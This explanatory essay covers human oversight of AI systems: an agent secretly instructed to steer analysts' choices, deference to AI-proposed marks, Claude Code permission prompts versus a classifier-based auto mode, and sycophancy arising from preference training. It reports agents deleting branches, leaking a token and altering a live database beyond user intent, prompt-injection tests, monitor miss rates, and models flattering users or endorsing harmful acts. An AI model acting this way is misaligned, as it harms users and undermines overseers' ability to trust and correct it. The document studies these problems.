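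For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This means the coin flip that picked the agent's option determined roughly 72% of the decisions, and in the other 28% the analyst would have chosen the same option either way. When analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

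In 77% of decisions, though, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so it wasn't overturning a settled opinion. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's preference for extending or ending the service had a smaller effect, moving the final recommendation by 17 points. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), though a study of 50 people could easily miss an effect of that size. The agent may have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier steps. The four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

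When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Participants who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily hiding its role, because an analyst who has to defend measuring yield per hectare will naturally give reasons for it, whoever suggested it. But a manager who reads those reasons can't tell how much of the decision was the analyst's own.

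This agent was more one-sided than an ordinary one because the researchers had told it to be. The study used a single task with artificial data. The analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started.

But ordinary agents have preferences too. When the researchers assigned the agent no preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Unlike a coin flip, a shared default pushes all analysts in the same direction. If ten teams face a choice on which analysts would normally split evenly, at least nine will agree about 2% of the time. If each team follows the same default 86% of the time, at least nine will agree 58% of the time, and readers may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers warn of such a false consensus,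 according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

### When there is no error to catch

Both options in this experiment were defensible, so analysts who followed the agent were not missing an error, and the study has no catch rate. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that research on overreliance normally assumes a right answer, and Benk and Sokol made the same argument about calibrated trust. An analyst who has no strong view on how to weight farms and accepts the agent's suggestion is behaving much like one who asks a colleague.

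The agent improved the work by the usual measures. IT之家 reported serious method or coding flaws in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The harm comes when people treat the analyst's signature as proof that someone weighed the alternatives. The cooperative could end a useful service because of four arbitrary choices, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would find none. Running the analysis with every combination of options would show whether the recommendation depends on those choices. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions, which an agent could probably run in a few minutes. If the versions lead to different recommendations, the cooperative should know that its data don't settle the question. Turner similarly wants analysts to be able to explain how their conclusions would change under the alternatives.

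An analyst who is used to accepting defensible suggestions may also accept bad ones. In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 233 people made financial and personal decisions with an AI adviser, and some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 87% of people called one kind of misleading adviser helpful and 79% called the other kind helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A satisfaction survey would show little difference between the first kind and the neutral adviser.

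Expertise may offer some protection against real errors in AI work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring test using the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. With only 20 participants, this evidence is suggestive at best.

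### Teachers told that an AI gave the mark

In a grading experiment, Goulas and colleagues found no sign that teachers checked a proposed mark more carefully when told it came from an AI. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI, and asked what mark the exercise deserved.

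When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. The label made no significant difference when the proposed mark was too lenient. Using a regression, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%, so the effect may be smaller than 22%.

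The proposed mark seems to have mattered more than its source. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, but when the proposed mark was three points too low, they left nearly half of that error uncorrected on average, even when they thought a colleague had proposed it. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points. They may also have been less careful than with their own students, since each marked one imaginary exercise for a €0.50 donation to charity.

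The teachers rated the AI well below the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, but left more of its harsh marks unchanged. Their reported trust again predicted their behavior poorly. The researchers attribute more than half of the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the AI was, but that explanation fits poorly with the low average ratings. Teachers also gave those ratings after choosing a mark, so they may partly have been justifying their choice. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the people a school might choose to supervise an AI grader.

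### What an even-handed agent would cost

The Anthropic researchers suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Either would make the product a little slower to use. If an agent asked for the analyst's view before each of the five decisions, and each answer took two minutes, the analyst would lose 10 of the 25 minutes the agent saves, worth $8.50 at $51 an hour. The analyst would still finish faster than without an agent, but might prefer a rival agent that didn't ask, because most of the benefit of asking would go to the cooperative.

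Anthropic sells the agent in this study and published an unflattering result about it, which is slight evidence against the idea that sellers avoid looking for such problems. But changing the agent's default behaviour would make the product less comfortable to use, which publishing a study does not.

Developers that buy ratings have a stronger reason to protect independent judgement, because they bear some of the loss when raters approve a model's mistakes. They may train the next model to repeat those mistakes. But they may not notice, since ratings that agree with the model make it look accurate. In the rating study, people with Gemini's help also reported higher confidence, so asking raters how sure they are wouldn't reveal the problem either. A developer could find it by giving some questions with known answers to raters with and without help, and comparing how many of the model's errors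 each group corrects.

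## Coding agents: approving commands one by one

Programmers who use a coding agent often have to judge its work one step at a time, whereas raters judge an AI's finished answer. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and reach other computers. Claude Code, the agent that the data analysts worked with, used to ask the user for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Programmers call such a request a permission prompt.

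The user has to catch the occasional command that would do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some examples from the company's incident log. Claude deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case it was working on the user's task but did more than the user intended. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection).

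Nearly all commands are harmless, so users click "approve" many times for each one they should reject. Over time they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

### How users escape the prompts

Users can click "don't ask again" for a type of command, write a rule that always allows it, or turn off every prompt with an option that Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions". They can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm. But a sandbox takes work to set up, and the isolation breaks down when the agent needs network access.

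Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how users treated the prompts by the middle of 2026:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users approved when Claude presented one | 61% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
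| Interactive sessions that started with all prompts off | 25% |

The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. So a large share of users dislike this check enough to turn it off, even when the option for doing so has a warning in its name.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The contrast with plans is also weaker than it looks, because users can reject a plan simply for proposing something they don't want. They have opinions about plans and mostly leave the commands to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only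 20% of those about how to do it.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users also give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

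Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching for trouble. That may be right, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. Watching also works better against long mistakes than quick ones. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong feature, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reads it.

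In a February 2026 publication, Anthropic concluded that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company would benefit if regulators agreed. By then it had measured how often people approved actions, but not how many dangerous actions they caught.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, much as airports test screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

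The researchers compared the testers with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The table is derived from Anthropic's figures.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
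| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's would have raised the number of commands stopped by only six, to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were less useful on the commands that most needed a second check. Auto mode missed only 116 commands, though, so the 5% figure is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

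Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more careless testers. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why testers approved five out of six dangerous commands near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work.

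### How well the comparison holds up

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The company doesn't describe the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't easily judge how obvious they were.

The testers also weren't working on their own code. They lost nothing by approving a deletion in a practice project, and a programmer with a year of work at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Even if programmers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, still far fewer than auto mode. These weaknesses therefore affect the size of the gap more than its direction.

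Anthropic doesn't report a false rejection rate for this study. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. Users reject 3% of permission prompts, but nobody knows how many of those rejections are mistakes.

The weakest point is that Anthropic compared auto mode with users who approve commands out of habit, and some people review them more carefully. In the earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. That is about nine misses, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The actions were collected because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the sample includes some that a person had caught. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who approves every action carefully.

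Outside firms also tested auto mode, but without human reviewers for comparison. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against it. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen auto mode, and its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

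### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

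An advantage of this comparison is that it uses people's own projects, but the users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, meaning those that customers or colleagues are using. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, and will look worse even if people check carefully.

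The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the safety systems flagged auto-mode and manual sessions. If they flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have caused more serious harm per session. The figures are compatible with the tester study but would be weak evidence on their own.

### Auto mode becomes the default

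On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped charging those users for the classifier's computing. On 22 October, it said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers were to get an email before their default changed.

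When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

One interpretation is that Anthropic replaced a check that had already failed. A prompt that stops one dangerous command in seven looks like oversight but provides little of it, and a quarter of sessions didn't even have the prompt. Anthropic also kept some friction. Auto mode ignores users' broadest allow rules and is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic's own staff also use auto mode by default, so the company would suffer some of the losses if it worked badly.

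The commercial interpretation is that Anthropic removed something its customers disliked. In the same announcement, Anthropic advertises that auto-mode users on business plans "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for merging into a project). The figure compares people who adopted auto mode with people who didn't. Auto mode may not have caused all of the difference, since keen programmers may adopt new features sooner, but the figure is a selling point either way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also published by Anthropic, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

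These motives don't conflict. In the incentive argument, a seller removes an unpopular check, so users catch fewer errors. The tester study suggests that in this case the more comfortable product catches more errors, at least for people who had been approving commands without checking them. The study can't show what Anthropic would have done if the prompts had been just as unpopular but had caught errors.

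The new default may also not reach the users who would gain most, because Anthropic left existing preferences in place. These users had turned off every prompt and so had no check at all. A user who had set a different default might get a one-time offer to switch, and nothing changed for those who had fixed their setting.

### Fewer prompts in better places

Anthropic's study had no group that received fewer prompts, or prompts only for risky actions. It can therefore show only that people are bad at approving commands when prompts are constant, not that they are bad at it in general.

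An automated classifier could decide which commands need the programmer's approval. Suppose 10,000 commands include ten dangerous ones. If the classifier catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, it will flag about nine dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. Nearly one prompt in five would then be for a dangerous command, compared with one in 1,000 if the agent asked about everything. Laboratory volunteers and radiologists missed fewer targets when targets were common, so a programmer might read those 49 prompts properly.

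A person who sees only the commands that a classifier flags can't catch a dangerous command that it allowed. They can only correct its false alarms or approve a dangerous command that it flagged. They can catch its misses only if the agent asks for some other reason, such as a rule that a person must approve anything that affects a production system.

Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and business software company, switches back to checking every action by hand when he works on production systems. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person, but shelved it when auto mode came out. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional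 article, and none of them reported a catch rate.

Their approach makes economic sense. Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day, one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and reading each prompt properly takes ten seconds and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. At $51 an hour, reading costs about $14 a day, or about $1,400 per dangerous command. That is worthwhile if a dangerous command would do more than about $1,800 of damage. If auto mode has already stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, the threshold rises to about $16,000. A production system can easily be worth that much, but a copy of a project on a laptop rarely is.

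Agents can also ask for approval less often if developers review their plans first. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tested a tool that marks the assumptions, decisions and planned checks in an agent's plan, so that developers can comment on each before coding starts. Sixteen developers planned one feature with the tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

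| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate requests and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Trust in the tool (out of 5) | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

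The developers also felt more in control with Waypoint, and 14 of the 16 said it gave them more confidence about large or risky changes. So people will sometimes prefer the version that takes more effort, if they can see what the effort is for. But the developers did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, and the researchers planted no errors in the plans. Better plans may have justified the extra trust, or the developers may have trusted the agent too much.

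People can also come to approve plans out of habit. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten other practitioners beforehand, and five said they had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". A trial that planted a serious mistake in some plans and a dangerous command in some prompts could show whether people are better at reviewing plans or individual commands.

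### Limiting what the agent can reach

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

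These limits leave the reviewer with less to catch. An agent that can't reach the production database can't delete it, so nobody has to watch for that. The inconvenience also moves to the start of a project, when someone has to decide what the agent may access. That is a better time to ask than after the fiftieth prompt. But limits also make the agent less useful, and an agent that needs the network or a password will keep running into them. Gusto combines the approaches by giving its agents narrow permissions before auto mode checks anything.

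OpenAI has moved in the same direction as Anthropic. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a separate reviewer agent gives final approval for certain actions. In the Trajectory Labs tests, prompt injections succeeded 19% of the time against an OpenAI model with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic commissioned those tests, and OpenAI has since released a new version that could change the result.

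Users of both companies' agents still set the task, and many review the finished code. If auto mode does lead to more pull requests, those reviewers will have more to read. According to figures Dubach cites, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but spent 91% more time on review. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that people who repeatedly review agents' pull requests approve more of them and comment less, so approval fatigue may move from the commands to the finished code.

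### Learning to program with an assistant

A person reviewing finished code must be able to read it and work out why it fails. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers still learn to do this when an AI helps them. Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellows programme.

The study recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. A random half could use a chat assistant able to write the whole solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

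The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill reviewers of AI code need most. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. The AI group found the tasks easier, but the group without AI felt they had learned more. Some AI users said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid closer attention, so they had some idea that they had learned less by using AI.

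The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
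| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who asked the AI about concepts scored 26 points higher than those who handed everything over to it, and took only two and a half minutes longer. Asking about concepts could therefore keep reviewers competent for little extra time. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

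The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost what they already knew. It is therefore most relevant to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators. The participants used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more because agents require even less from the user.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people who used AI with scaffolding (structured support). When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the scaffolded group.

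Programming skill may matter less than these results suggest if agents become good enough at fixing their own code. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people outside software jobs succeeded almost as often as programmers, with clear evidence of success in 26% of sessions compared with 30%. Knowledge of the subject mattered more, with rates of 15% for people who seemed to be novices at the task and 28–33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. However, an AI model rated both knowledge and success from the same transcripts, and it judged knowledge partly by whether the user corrected Claude. Users can also finish a task without noticing a hidden error in it.

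Companies sell tools that make people think, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and similar learning modes in Claude Code, both mentioned by Shen and Tamkin. But people often choose the easier option even when they have agreed not to. In two of the pilot studies for the Trio experiment, 25–35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Programmers can also badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they regularly worked on. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, according to Dubach, the developers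 still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

The trial did not measure whether programmers caught errors. It is relevant here because customers choose tools partly by how fast the tools feel. If programmers can be that wrong about their own time, their irritation with a prompt and their satisfaction with a smoother tool are poor evidence of how much time they lose or save.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The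 experiment therefore missed some of the work where AI helps most.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. Measuring value includes work that people wouldn't have attempted without AI, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that had failed in the first trial.

The reluctance to work without AI would also make it harder to keep reviewers in practice. One METR participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Airlines require pilots to practise in simulators, and a software company could ask its programmers to write some code by hand. Unlike simulator time, this produces useful work. If AI cuts the time for a task by 18%, four hours of unaided work a month would have taken about 3 hours and 17 minutes with AI. The extra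 43 minutes would cost about $37 at $51 an hour. The cost would be much higher for tasks like those another METR participant avoided submitting, which took two hours with AI and 20 without.

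## Chat assistants trained on what users like

Someone who asks a chat assistant whether they treated their sister unfairly can't test the answer the way a programmer can test an agent's code by running it. Usually nobody else reads the answer, so if the assistant wrongly takes their side, only they can catch an error that is pleasant to hear. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

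Chat users also help train the assistants they are supposed to check, because developers use ratings to decide which answers a model should give more often. Users who dislike criticism can therefore teach an assistant to stop offering it by rating it badly, whereas a driver who dislikes a warning can at most persuade the carmaker to remove it.

### How ratings become behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the maker of ChatGPT updates its models. The company starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published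 rules, and whether users like it.

People can't rate every answer during training, so developers often collect a limited number of ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The raters may be paid workers who compare two answers, or users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

A common kind of reward model scores each answer. Under this model, people prefer the first of two answers with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first score minus the second. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.

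This method rewards an error if the answer containing it wins most comparisons. Suppose a user's business plan contains a mistake. One answer points it out, and the other praises the plan. Raters who notice the mistake prefer the first answer, but 80% of those who miss it prefer the praise. If 30% of raters notice, the praise wins 56% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8), and the reward model scores it 0.24 points higher. The answer that points out the mistake wins only if more than 37.5% of raters notice it.

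Training can turn that narrow majority into a strong tendency to praise. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and a number *β* sets the size of the penalty. At the best trade-off between score and penalty, the odds of praise rise by a factor of *e*^(0.24/*β*). With *β* at 0.1, that factor is about 11, so an assistant that used to praise such plans half the time would now praise them 92% of the time. Real training is messier, and other reward signals may favour the honest answer. But the example shows that the assistant can learn to make the errors most raters miss, which is why the raters' catch rate matters so much.

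### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. It finished the release the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

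The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

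Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through its standard evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test against the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

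The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It counted thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. These measure much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on the test too. The expert testers, who did notice something, used a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

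OpenAI's account is good evidence that the company let user approval outweigh a warning, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, it released several changes together, and it didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without that data. It also had a reason to favor this explanation, because a technical mistake is less embarrassing than a decision to make the product more flattering.

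There is one report of such a decision. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* states that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said flattery was deliberately trained in after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. If accurate, this is almost exactly what the incentive argument predicts. But it is a second-hand report of one person's recollection, without any data on how users reacted.

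OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the model. It also planned to listen more to its expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Finally, it promised to let users choose between several personalities, which would help people who want blunt advice, though the people who most need blunt advice may not choose it.

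### How often assistants take the user's side

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a more general tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, five months before the update.

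On general requests for advice, human answers approved of what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%. The paper's summary gives the overall gap as "49% more often", which readers could mistake for a ratio, though 87% is more than twice 39%. These rates exclude answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which left only 885 of 3,027 questions for a typical model.

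The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models had to give a one-word verdict on these posts, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. They sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, ranging from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen, a Chinese model. Random verdicts would also favour the writer half the time, so the average alone can't distinguish favouritism from poor judgement, though Qwen's 79% is harder to explain by guessing.

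A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved of the act in 47% of the responses that took a clear position.

Sycophantic answers can be hard to recognise because they often sound detached. In an example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user asked if it was wrong to have deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The girlfriend, who bears much of the harm from that error, could not rate the answer.

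### Experiments on flattering advice

Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong, and wrote a message to the other person. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The second varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

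In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table shows how much the flattering version changed people's answers compared with the critical one. Trust was scored from 0 to 7, and everything else from 1 to 7.

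| Effect of flattery on | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
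| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. In the messages people wrote, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

People rated advice lower for quality and trust when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. They also called the flattering and critical versions objective at about the same rate, according to Stanford University. So neither distrust of AI nor a sense of what objective advice sounds like protected them from flattery.

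Because these experiments had no neutral version, they show that people prefer agreement to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues say that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which made a neutral condition hard to create. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical version to disapprove of whatever the person had done. They had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of these people had probably behaved reasonably and were right to rate the criticism badly. The ambiguity also meant that nobody knew which advice was wrong, so the experiment has no catch rate.

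The preference was modest. Based on the spread of ratings in the live chat, a random person with the flattering version would rate its quality higher than a random person with the critical version would rate theirs about 59% of the time. But training can amplify a modest preference. Under the assumptions of the business-plan example, a 59% majority would lead the assistant to choose flattery 97% of the time.

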